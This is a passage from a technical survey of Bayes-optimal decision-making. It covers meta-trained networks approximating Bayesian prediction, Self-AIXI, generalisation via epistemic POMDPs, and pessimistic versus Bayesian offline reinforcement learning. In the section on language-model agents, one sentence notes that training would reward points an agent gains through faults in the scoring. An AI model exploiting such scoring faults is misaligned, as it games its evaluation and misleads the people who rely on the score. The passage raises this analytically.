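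The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal only if $q = \xi$, so the network with the lowest loss predicts exactly as the mixture does. For the next symbol, this means

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})} = \sum_\theta w(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is $w(\theta \mid x_{<t}) = w(\theta)P_\theta(x_{<t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. The best network therefore outputs the posterior average, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior.

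Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the second coin and 100 from the first. Of these, about 320 + 20 = 340 continue with another head. A network that has seen one head therefore gets the lowest loss by predicting heads with probability 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the second coin has probability 0.8 after one head, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

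If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss, after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten such tosses. Its plotted memory states formed almost the same grid as the possible counts of heads and tails.

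The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture and training finds the minimum. It doesn't cover sequences that never occur in training. Ortega and colleagues add that the number of different predictions to learn can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, unless many histories lead to the same prediction, as with coin flips.

### From prediction to action

The same argument works for a policy with memory. If training draws tasks with weights $w(\theta)$ and rewards the policy $\pi$ in each, it maximises

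$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\, V_\theta^\pi$$

This is the Bayes-optimal objective, with the task distribution as the prior. A policy that maximises it from the start also acts Bayes-optimally after every history it can reach, because if it acted suboptimally after one of them, changing its behaviour there would increase the objective.

In the previous section's example of two slot machines, trying the unknown machine first earns 1.108 on average, while always using the known one earns 1.10. If training draws a new probability for the unknown machine in every episode and lets the agent pull twice, reinforcement learning favours exploring, without computing a posterior. But the difference in earnings is small compared with the luck in each episode, so detecting it at two standard errors would take about 60,000 episodes of each policy. The agent avoids the computation that a Bayesian planner does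 during each decision, but needs a lot of computation in training instead.

Training for reward is also harder than training for prediction, because nobody can show the network the right action. Ortega and colleagues consider an easier alternative for cases where an expert knows the best policy for each task, which is to train the network to predict the expert's actions without telling it the task. The trained network then does Thompson sampling, which isn't Bayes-optimal. In the example with models A, B and C, it would never inspect first, because an expert who knows the model never needs to.

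### Networks compared with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, with coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurements, and four were bandits with two machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten recurrent networks per task, for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the bandits, and compared them with the exact solutions over 500 episodes.

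The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian agents, and separate training runs converged to the same behaviour. The bandit comparison used Gittins indices, which are exactly optimal only if play never ends, so on those tasks the networks were close to a very good policy but not necessarily an optimal one. Networks without a recurrent memory saw only the last few steps, and they did much worse when that window was short.

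To study how the networks compute, Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate the first one's memory into the statistics that a Bayesian agent keeps, such as the counts of wins and losses. An exact agent that started from the translated statistics gave nearly the same outputs as the network. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks' memory also contains irrelevant details, such as the order of heads and tails. The outputs are better evidence of Bayesian computation than the memory states are, because in the bandit tasks even an untrained network's memory could be translated well. A large random network's memory retains a trace of every input, including those that don't affect its output.

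A Bayesian account should also predict what a network can't do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks and Transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on 256,000 sequences of 100 coin tosses. The coins' biases were uniformly random. They then looked for a prefix, a short input placed before the real tosses, that would adapt a network to a new task without changing its weights.

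A prefix should work in principle for a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, because enough tosses concentrate the posterior on that bias. No prefix should work for an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, because the mixture needs a posterior with two peaks, and any record of tosses gives only one when the prior is uniform. In the experiments, a tuned prefix of length 6 was optimal for the single coin, but none was optimal for the mixture, even at length 25. Changing the networks' weights did work for the mixture.

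The successful prefix doesn't fit the theory, because it was a "soft" one, made of arbitrary numbers that correspond to no possible toss. Six real tosses can bring the prediction to 1/8 or 2/8, but not to 0.2, and they leave the bias uncertain. The soft prefix put the network into a state that no six real tosses could have produced. A similar prefix made an untrained Transformer predict nearly optimally for 50 steps, after which it quickly got worse. So a network can behave like a Bayesian on ordinary inputs and still respond to unusual ones in ways that have nothing to do with updating beliefs.

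### Networks with separate beliefs, values and self-models

A plain recurrent network has no separate part for tracking beliefs and must learn to do so in training. VariBAD, a method that Luisa Zintgraf and coauthors published in 2020, adds such a part. One network takes the history as input and outputs an approximate posterior, given as a mean and a variance for each of a few hidden numbers that describe the task. It is trained together with a second network, which uses its output to predict rewards and next states. The policy receives the current state and the approximate posterior, so it can act differently when the variance is high. The approximation can fail, for example if the true posterior has two separate peaks and the network can represent only one.

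Other methods learn values directly, without a model of the world. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that such methods can be Bayes-optimal in principle, but that all existing ones could fall arbitrarily far short. Many of them maintain a posterior over values but plan with it poorly. Some plan as if the agent's beliefs would never change, so they assign no value to an action whose only benefit is information.

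The method Fellows and colleagues propose estimates values for whole histories instead of single states. It learns a probability distribution over one number, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which is much simpler than a distribution over all possible next observations. One part of the network represents chance in the environment, and another represents uncertainty from lack of data. They tested the method on a search-and-rescue task, a larger version of the tiger problem, in which the agent must give up some reward to listen before it acts. The method solved the task, while two leading methods failed. They used idealised versions of those two so that poor training couldn't explain the failure. Their method is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal only if optimisation is complete, but in this task a few optimisation steps per observation were enough to come close.

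Self-AIXI, from Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaces looking ahead with self-prediction. It has a posterior over world-models, as AIXI does, and a second posterior $\omega$ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, Q_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}, a)$$

where $Q_\nu^\pi$ is the value under model $\nu$ of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. The agent optimises only the present action and assumes that it will later behave as it predicts. Each choice is at least as good as its prediction of itself. As it observes these better choices, its self-model improves, and so do the values it uses for the next choice.

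Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. The proof requires that the agent's own policy be among those it considers, and that the agent isn't much worse off after actions it never takes than after those it does take. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in unusual cases. To see why it matters, suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.6 or open a box containing two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The agent knows which lever gives 1, but predicts that it would choose at random. It therefore values opening the box at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. If it never opens the box, it gets no direct evidence that it would choose the right lever.

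Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is incomputable. Catt and colleagues approximated both with context-tree weighting and found that the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. They suggest that language models could serve as the predictors, but note that the guarantees no longer hold if the self-predictor isn't Bayesian.

### Why a few training environments aren't enough

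Researchers often have only a limited number of training environments, and the agent sees them repeatedly. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns to feed otters in several zoos. A map at each entrance shows where the otters are. The robot can read the map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After enough training, it knows the training maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in every training zoo. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, it should look through the windows instead.

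The environment is fully observable because the map shows everything the robot needs to know, but the otters' location is still hidden from a robot that can't read every map reliably. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Given the training data, the agent has a posterior over complete environments, including how they behave in situations it hasn't met. Each test episode in the epistemic POMDP takes place in an environment drawn from this posterior, and the agent isn't told which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in this process equals its expected reward at test time, so the best policy for new situations is the Bayes-optimal one, even if the agent gets only one episode and no further training.

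Standard methods train a policy to be optimal in the training environments, where it doesn't need to account for uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues show this with an agent that guesses what is in a picture until it is right and receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to pick one answer per picture and keep repeating it, because its first answer was always correct on the training pictures.

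Suppose the agent should give "shirt" a probability of 0.64 and "coat" 0.36, and an episode allows at most 20 guesses. If it always answers "shirt", it makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses on average. If it tries "coat" after the first failure, it averages 0.36. An agent without memory can't switch after a failure, but it can choose randomly between the two answers. It does best when it chooses each with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief (0.8 for "shirt" and 0.6 for "coat"), which gives about 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

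Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained to be optimal in one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily badly on average across them. Combining such policies may not help, since the Bayes-optimal action can be suboptimal in every environment. In the example with models A, B and C, inspecting first is not the best action in any single model, but it does best on average. Adding randomness everywhere, a common way to make policies more robust, can also fail, because the agent should be random only where it is unsure.

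Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation, LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training environments and penalises differences between them. The final policy favours any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, and LEEP didn't. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of a posterior, so the gains are stronger evidence that taking some account of uncertainty helps than that LEEP is close to Bayes-optimal.

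### How much research aims at Bayes-optimality?

Some work in reinforcement learning is an attempt to approximate the Bayes-optimal agent, but a lot of it has a different goal.

The clearest cases are methods that state a prior and try to maximise expected reward under it, such as Bayes-adaptive planning, Monte Carlo AIXI, Self-AIXI and Bayesian Exploration Networks. Not all methods called Bayesian do this. Thompson sampling uses a posterior but doesn't plan ahead to gain information, and Fellows and colleagues found that value-based methods before Bayesian Exploration Networks were solving a different problem.

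Training over a distribution of tasks has the same objective, even when a paper doesn't mention Bayes, but the policy needs memory to achieve it. Robotics researchers, for example, often vary friction or surface textures in a simulator so that a policy will work under many conditions. A policy that can't remember what just happened can't infer the friction and adapt. Training then finds the best compromise for all conditions, which may be much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy.

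Much research instead seeks the best policy for one environment, such as a particular game, without reference to beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues write that much of the field has focused on mastering a specific task. Catt and colleagues list the well-known game-playing algorithms DQN and MuZero as practical but not Bayes-optimal. This approach is reasonable in a simulator that can be restarted at will, because mistakes in training waste only computing time and the agent doesn't need to minimize them.

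In many environments without traps, the two goals converge because a Bayesian agent with enough experience also learns the best policy. This doesn't hold in general. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a Bayes-optimal policy may never become optimal in the true environment if the agent expects exploring to sacrifice too much reward. That would be a failure for an algorithm meant to master one game, but it may be the right decision for a Bayesian agent given its prior.

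Training on one environment can also resemble training on many. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory can learn to adapt even from a single endless stream of experience. Its memory must repeatedly return to some earlier state, and each return acts like the start of a new episode, in which the world may be in a different condition. A rich enough environment therefore contains its own distribution of tasks, though the designer doesn't control that distribution.

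Current language-model agents mostly fit the approach of training over many tasks. Developers first train a model to predict text, which minimises log loss over documents from a huge number of unknown sources. They then use reinforcement learning on many automatically scored problems, such as mathematics questions and programming jobs. The model can see a record of its earlier steps, which serves as memory. The choice of training problems acts as an implicit prior.

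Reinforcement learning on many tasks pushes language-model agents in a Bayesian direction, but it isn't a pure example of training a network to act as a Bayesian would. A mathematics question usually states all the relevant facts, so the difficulty is in the reasoning and there is little hidden information to explore. Programming tasks are closer to the theory, since an agent often has to read files and run tests to find out what is wrong. Developers also reuse problems, and a model that has memorised an answer gets no further reward for being able to search for it. Similarly, an agent that trains repeatedly on one binary tree in *Beyond Markovian* can learn where the reward is instead of how to look for it. Even perfect training would produce the Bayes-optimal policy for the score, including any points the agent can get through faults in the scoring. The training therefore doesn't necessarily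 lead to good decisions under a prior that anyone would endorse.

### Do large networks approximate universal prediction?

No network could exactly match AIXI's universal mixture over all computable environments, but a large one might come close on data that matters. Ebtekar and Cohen treat AIXI as an idealisation of large neural networks' tendency to favour simple explanations, and cite three studies of that tendency from 2024 and 2025. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments on a small version of the mixture, in which networks learned near-optimal prediction of sequences produced by short random programs. Genewein and colleagues argue that models should get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

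This evidence is strongest on small tasks, where researchers know the exact answer. Nobody can write down a large language model's training distribution or compute the correct posterior average, so its predictions can't be compared directly with the Bayesian ones. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, limited network capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may all keep such models from reaching the Bayesian solution. A preference for simplicity is also only one part of Bayesian prediction, which requires giving each hypothesis the right weight and updating those weights correctly as evidence arrives.

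An exact Bayesian predictor has no difficulty with longer sequences, so testing networks on sequences longer than those they trained on helps show whether they have learned a general procedure. Mikulik and colleagues' networks, trained on 20 steps, still did well at 30. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), where the source of the data changed from time to time, every type of network got worse as sequences grew beyond the training length. These networks had learned to match Bayes' rule on familiar sequences but had not learned a procedure that works at any length.

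A predictor is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. The posterior average is calibrated on the training distribution, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other data. Suppose a perfect Bayesian predictor for the mixture of 20% and 80% coins is given a fair coin, which lands heads 52 times and tails 48 times. The predictor assigns the 80% coin 256 times the probability of the 20% coin, and predicts heads with a probability of about 0.80. The correct probability is 0.5, so a network can be miscalibrated on new data even if it has learned its training distribution perfectly.

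A network can therefore be overconfident on new data because it computes the posterior badly, or because it computes it well from a prior that leaves out the truth. The two causes are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs alone. AIXI avoids the second by including every computable environment in its prior, but a network's training data can't cover them all. Even a network with the right prior and a tiny average error can be badly wrong after a rare observation, as Suwandi's two-step example showed.

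### Training an agent to be cautious

The methods described so far train agents for average performance. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such agents are indifferent to risk, because they consider only expected reward. They are also indifferent to ambiguity: they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. The paper changes the training procedure and finds, in standard decision-making experiments, that agents become sensitive to both.

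Ortega and colleagues suggest doing this by reweighting the training tasks according to how well the current policy performs. Giving more weight to the tasks where it does badly resembles the multiplicative-weights method, which solves the worst-case problem through a series of Bayesian problems. The network would replace the Bayes-optimal planner, so each round would start from a nearly trained policy instead of from scratch.

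But training can give more weight only to tasks that it includes. A task with a weight of one in a million has a 77% chance of never appearing in 256,000 random draws, the number of sequences in the coin experiments. The copy in the 50-bit example is far rarer and would almost certainly never appear in any training run. A designer could add tasks in which some unprecedented event ends all reward, and a network might learn from them to be cautious about similar events. For events unlike those, the network's behaviour would depend on how it generalises, which the log-loss argument doesn't guarantee.

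## Learning from fixed data: pessimism against Bayesian averaging

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent chooses a policy from recorded data and can't try anything out first. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as possible uses. Nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students, and experiments on them can do harm, but records of ordinary practice already exist. Most current offline methods are pessimistic, and many run on ordinary hardware, so some kinds of pessimism are tractable.

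### Why actions with little data look good

The obvious method is to estimate each action's value from the data and pick the action with the highest estimate, but an action with few records can have a high estimate by luck.

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The first has paid 7,000 times in 10,000 tries and the second 4 times in 4. The raw success rates are 0.7 and 1, so the obvious method picks the second arm. A pessimist uses the lower end of a margin of error instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the observed rate after $n$ tries, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the lower ends are

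$$0.7 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.69 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{8}} \approx 0.32$$

so the pessimist picks the first arm. A Bayesian with a uniform prior estimates the rates as 7,001/10,002 ≈ 0.70 and 5/6 ≈ 0.83, and picks the second.

The Bayesian's choice is reasonable, because under the uniform prior the second arm has an 83% chance of being better. But the choice depends on the prior. If the agent starts as though it had already seen three successes and three failures on each arm, its estimate for the second arm is only 8/12 ≈ 0.67, and it picks the first. The pessimist needs no prior but requires more data to switch, since the second arm would have to succeed 19 times in a row before its lower bound exceeded the first arm's.

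Having many options makes the problem worse. Suppose the machine also has 100 arms that each pay half the time, and each has four recorded tries. The chance that at least one of them paid on all four is 99.8%. An agent that goes by raw success rates will probably choose such an arm and earn 0.5 per pull instead of 0.7. A Bayesian with a uniform prior makes the same mistake, because that prior gives rates near 1 the same probability as rates near one half. A prior reflecting that most arms pay about half the time would prevent it.

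The errors also spread when there are many steps. An agent that works backward computes the value of a state from the best-looking action in the next state, which is often the action whose value it has overestimated most. It then passes this error on to every earlier state that leads to that state.

### Data coverage and what pessimism guarantees

Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of arm $a$ and $R^-(a)$ its lower bound. The pessimist chooses the arm $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold, then for any arm $a$,

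$$R(\hat a) \ \ge\ R^-(\hat a) \ \ge\ R^-(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(a) - R(\hat a) \ \le\ R(a) - R^-(a)$$

The uncertainty about arm $a$ alone therefore limits how much worse the pessimist can do than arm $a$. If an arm has been tried 10,000 times, the pessimist does at most 0.027 worse than that arm, however many badly tested arms there are. If an arm has been tried only four times, the margin of error is wider than the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the loss.

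With many states, the equivalent of the number of tries is coverage. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^D(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

A low $C_\pi$ means that the data contain plenty of examples of everything $\pi$ does. If $\pi$ ever does something that the data don't include, $C_\pi$ is infinite. For the pessimistic methods, a typical guarantee is that the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi$ by at most about

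$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|\,|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $n$ is the number of recorded steps, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of value functions and policies under consideration. The agent can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the best one. Without pessimism, the guarantee has the largest coefficient of any policy in place of $C_\pi$.

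The difference can be large. If an episode has ten left-or-right choices and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are 1,024 paths, and no dataset can cover all of them with a coefficient below 1,024. But if a tenth of the recorded episodes followed one good path, the coefficient for that path is about 10, so a pessimistic algorithm needs only about a hundredth as much data for the same guarantee.

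Pessimism isn't the best rule for every dataset, however. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied agents that choose the arm with the highest value of $\hat\mu + \alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the arm's average reward over its $n$ tries in the data. The agent is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative and optimistic if it is positive. In the worst case, the optimist, the pessimist and the agent that ignores uncertainty ($\alpha = 0$) all do equally well, up to a logarithmic factor. On particular problems, the pessimist does better if the data include many tries of a good arm, while the optimist does better if only the bad arms are well tested, because it then picks an arm it knows little about. Xiao and colleagues also proved that any rule that does as well as possible in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best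 choice in another.

They still give some reasons to prefer pessimism. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, are well tested, the pessimistic algorithm has a better bound on its loss than the optimistic one in at least 251 of 252 cases. Pessimism is also optimal under a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best arm's value in each problem. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) similarly notes that pessimism may have no special status in offline learning, but is an effective way to get guarantees relative to a policy that the data covers well.

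### Penalties for rare actions

The cheapest method with a strong guarantee subtracts a margin of error at every state and action. Jiang and Xie describe a version called PEVI, by Jin and coauthors. The agent works backward, and at each round it computes

$$f_k^-(s,a) = \hat f_k(s,a) - b_k(s,a)$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the estimated reward plus the discounted pessimistic value of the best next action, and $b_k$ is the margin of error of that estimate. In a small environment, $b_k$ shrinks with the square root of the number of times that state and action appear in the data, so it is 50 times larger after 4 tries than after 10,000. The agent's loss compared with any policy is at most twice the sum of the discounted margins of error that policy would encounter.

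This algorithm is efficient when the agent can list the states, or when rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action. In the linear case, the penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. With neural networks, nobody knows how to compute a reliable margin of error for every input. A common shortcut is to treat the network's last layer as the features, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

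Another method takes even less compute. It penalises the agent for choosing actions more often than the recorded policy did, usually in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio. The penalty is weak because the logarithm grows slowly. Taking an action 1,000 times as often as in the data adds only 6.9 units to the penalty. Jiang and Xie cite work on training language models from human feedback in which such penalties weren't enough to keep the policy close to the data.

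### Penalties for disagreement between models

A more expensive method trains several models of the environment on the same data and treats their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. The agent then plans in the learned models, but with the reward reduced:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $U$ is the disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the models' predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. A well-known example is MOPO. Another, MOReL, is stricter and treats any action on which the models disagree too much as leading to a permanent state with a large penalty.

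If the penalty is always at least as large as the error the learned model could cause, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value. The argument for the arms then applies, and the agent does nearly as well as any policy with small penalties. Chang and coauthors proved such a result for some structured environments, including those a Gaussian process can describe. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, because models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The computation is routine, though, and grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

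### The minimum over everything that fits the data

The most general method considers every model that fits the data about as well as the best one does. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) apply the max-min rule to this set of models, and call their version constrained pessimistic policy optimization.

If the true model is in the class, the chosen policy can perform nearly as well as any policy the data covers, including one whose actions depend on the whole history. The method needs no special structure in the environment, and the data it requires grows only polynomially with the complexity of the class. But planning for the worst of even two known transition models is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is efficient for every class would imply that P = NP.

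One can instead take the minimum over value functions. The set then contains every function that nearly satisfies the backward equation on the data, and a policy's score is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it. Done literally, this requires going through every policy. Jiang and Xie describe a faster algorithm, PSPI, which starts with random actions. In each round it finds the most pessimistic value function $f_k$ for the current policy $\pi_k$, then shifts the policy toward the actions that $f_k$ favours:

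$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)}$$

At the end, the agent picks one of the policies at random for each episode. PSPI reverses the roles in the multiplicative-weights method by adjusting weights on actions instead of models and calling an adversary instead of a planner.

When value functions are linear in known features, finding the most pessimistic one is a convex problem, so PSPI is efficient. With neural networks, two networks must be trained against each other, which is difficult, and practical versions use an approximation that loses the guarantee. PSPI also doesn't extend to minimizing over models when the transitions are uncertain. Its proof adds up the improvements over many rounds at the states a fixed comparison policy visits, but that policy visits different states under different models. The proof does work if only the rewards are uncertain.

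Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian alternative that avoids the minimum. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy by one small step in that model. It needs no penalty and also learns a nearly optimal policy from partial coverage. But the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. If the true environment has low probability under the prior, the agent may do much worse.

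### Pessimism as a robust decision process

These methods look different, but many can be described as planning against an adversary. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) give this description for two common types in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*.

The first type has no model of the world and, in each state, considers only the actions that the data contain for that state. Ni and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of models. In all of these models, recorded actions have their recorded consequences, and an unrecorded action leads to a state that the agent can never leave, where the reward can be anything between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. In the worst model, the agent receives $-r_{\max}$ forever, for a total of $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it avoids unrecorded actions if it can.

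This worst model resembles the copies in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. But an offline agent can find it just by checking whether a state and action are in the data. If states recur often enough for this check to be useful, the agent doesn't have to keep track of a huge list of very improbable models and search through it.

The second type uses penalties, which correspond to an adversary who must pay to change the model. Let $P^*$ be the starting model and $V$ the value of the next state. The adversary can choose any other model $P$ but pays $\alpha$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P^*$, a measure of how different two distributions are. The value the agent can count on is then

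$$\min_P\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[V] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)\big\} = -\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{P^*}(V)}{2\alpha}$$

where the approximation holds for large $\alpha$. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average is 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ the pessimistic value is 0.38, with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.07, and as $\alpha$ goes to 0 it approaches the worst case, 0. A penalty is therefore a compromise between averaging and taking the minimum. The uncertainty is rectangular, because the adversary moves separately at each state and action.

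The formula doesn't exactly match practical methods. Its variance comes from chance within one model, while MOPO and its successors use the spread across a group of learned models, which also reflects a lack of data. Ni and colleagues treat this spread as a practical substitute for the variance.

### A Bayesian method without penalties

Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need pessimism. Their agent uses a policy with memory and aims for Bayes-optimal behaviour in the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues. It can't experiment before deployment, but it can adapt afterward to what happens.

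They illustrate the advantage with a two-armed slot machine whose first arm pays half the time. The data contain pulls of only that arm. A group of models trained on the data disagrees about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. The agent then gets 100 pulls. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the pessimistic agent pulls the first arm every time. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm for a while and keeps whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the pessimist if the second arm is worse, and much better if the second arm is better. If every payout rate for the second arm is equally likely, the pessimist averages 0.5 per pull, while an agent that knew the better arm from the start would average 0.625. The Bayesian agent can gain much of that difference because a bad pull loses so little reward. Trying the second arm would be much less attractive if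 it could destroy the machine.

Scaling this up brings back the problem of overestimated values, since there is no longer a penalty to hold them down. The method, NEUBAY, deals with this mainly by imagining long futures. After $H$ imagined steps, the estimated value of an action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H\,\hat Q$$

where the $\hat r$ are rewards predicted by a model and $\hat Q$ is the agent's own estimate of everything after that. Most of the overestimation is in $\hat Q$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\hat Q$ has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500.

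Small errors in a model accumulate over long imagined futures. Ni and colleagues use 100 equally weighted neural networks as the posterior and follow one network throughout each imagined future. They normalise the signals inside the networks to keep predictions from growing without limit. An imagined future ends when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. In most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the imagined futures were at least 64 to 512 steps long, depending on the task, while most earlier methods used 1 to 20 steps. On one dataset, training the networks took 6 hours and training the agent took another 4.4 hours on a single graphics processor.

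The method has no penalty, but it isn't a pure test of Bayesian averaging, because disagreement among its models still determines how far the agent relies on them. Slow learning and a large share of real data in training also help keep the estimated values down.

### How the two sides compare

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The next table compares NEUBAY's average score on each benchmark with that of the best conservative method or, for the last two benchmarks, the best conservative method that learns a model.

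| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL, running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, finding a goal in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

Conservative methods have the higher score on every average, though the scores reported for them are the best of many methods. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. For example, on a dataset from a moderately skilled two-legged walker, it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4.

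The results depend strongly on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as recordings of random actions, and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. This partly fits the slot-machine example. Staying close to the recorded behaviour has little value if that behaviour is poor. But when the recordings show decent behaviour and little else, an agent that tries something different has to rely on models trained on no relevant data.

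A cleaner comparison adds penalties to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. The table shows average scores for five penalty strengths $\lambda$, excluding the Adroit and AntMaze tasks where the method scored zero.

| | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
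| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties usually lowered scores, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On a dataset from a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also somewhat favours the Bayesian approach, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to work well without a penalty.

Long imagined futures mattered more than the choice of penalty. When the agent stopped imagining at a lower level of disagreement, one that a tenth of the recorded steps exceed, its D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Conservative methods can also use long futures; Ni and colleagues mention one, ADM-v2, that imagines entire 1,000-step episodes and does well. Removing the agent's memory lowered its D4RL average to 75.8 and its AntMaze average from 43.2 to 1.3, but slightly raised its NeoRL average, to 66.8.

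Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is usual in this research. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't do it, because it would mean testing bad policies on patients, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by testing policies under the learned posterior instead. They also say users can restore the penalties where safety is critical.

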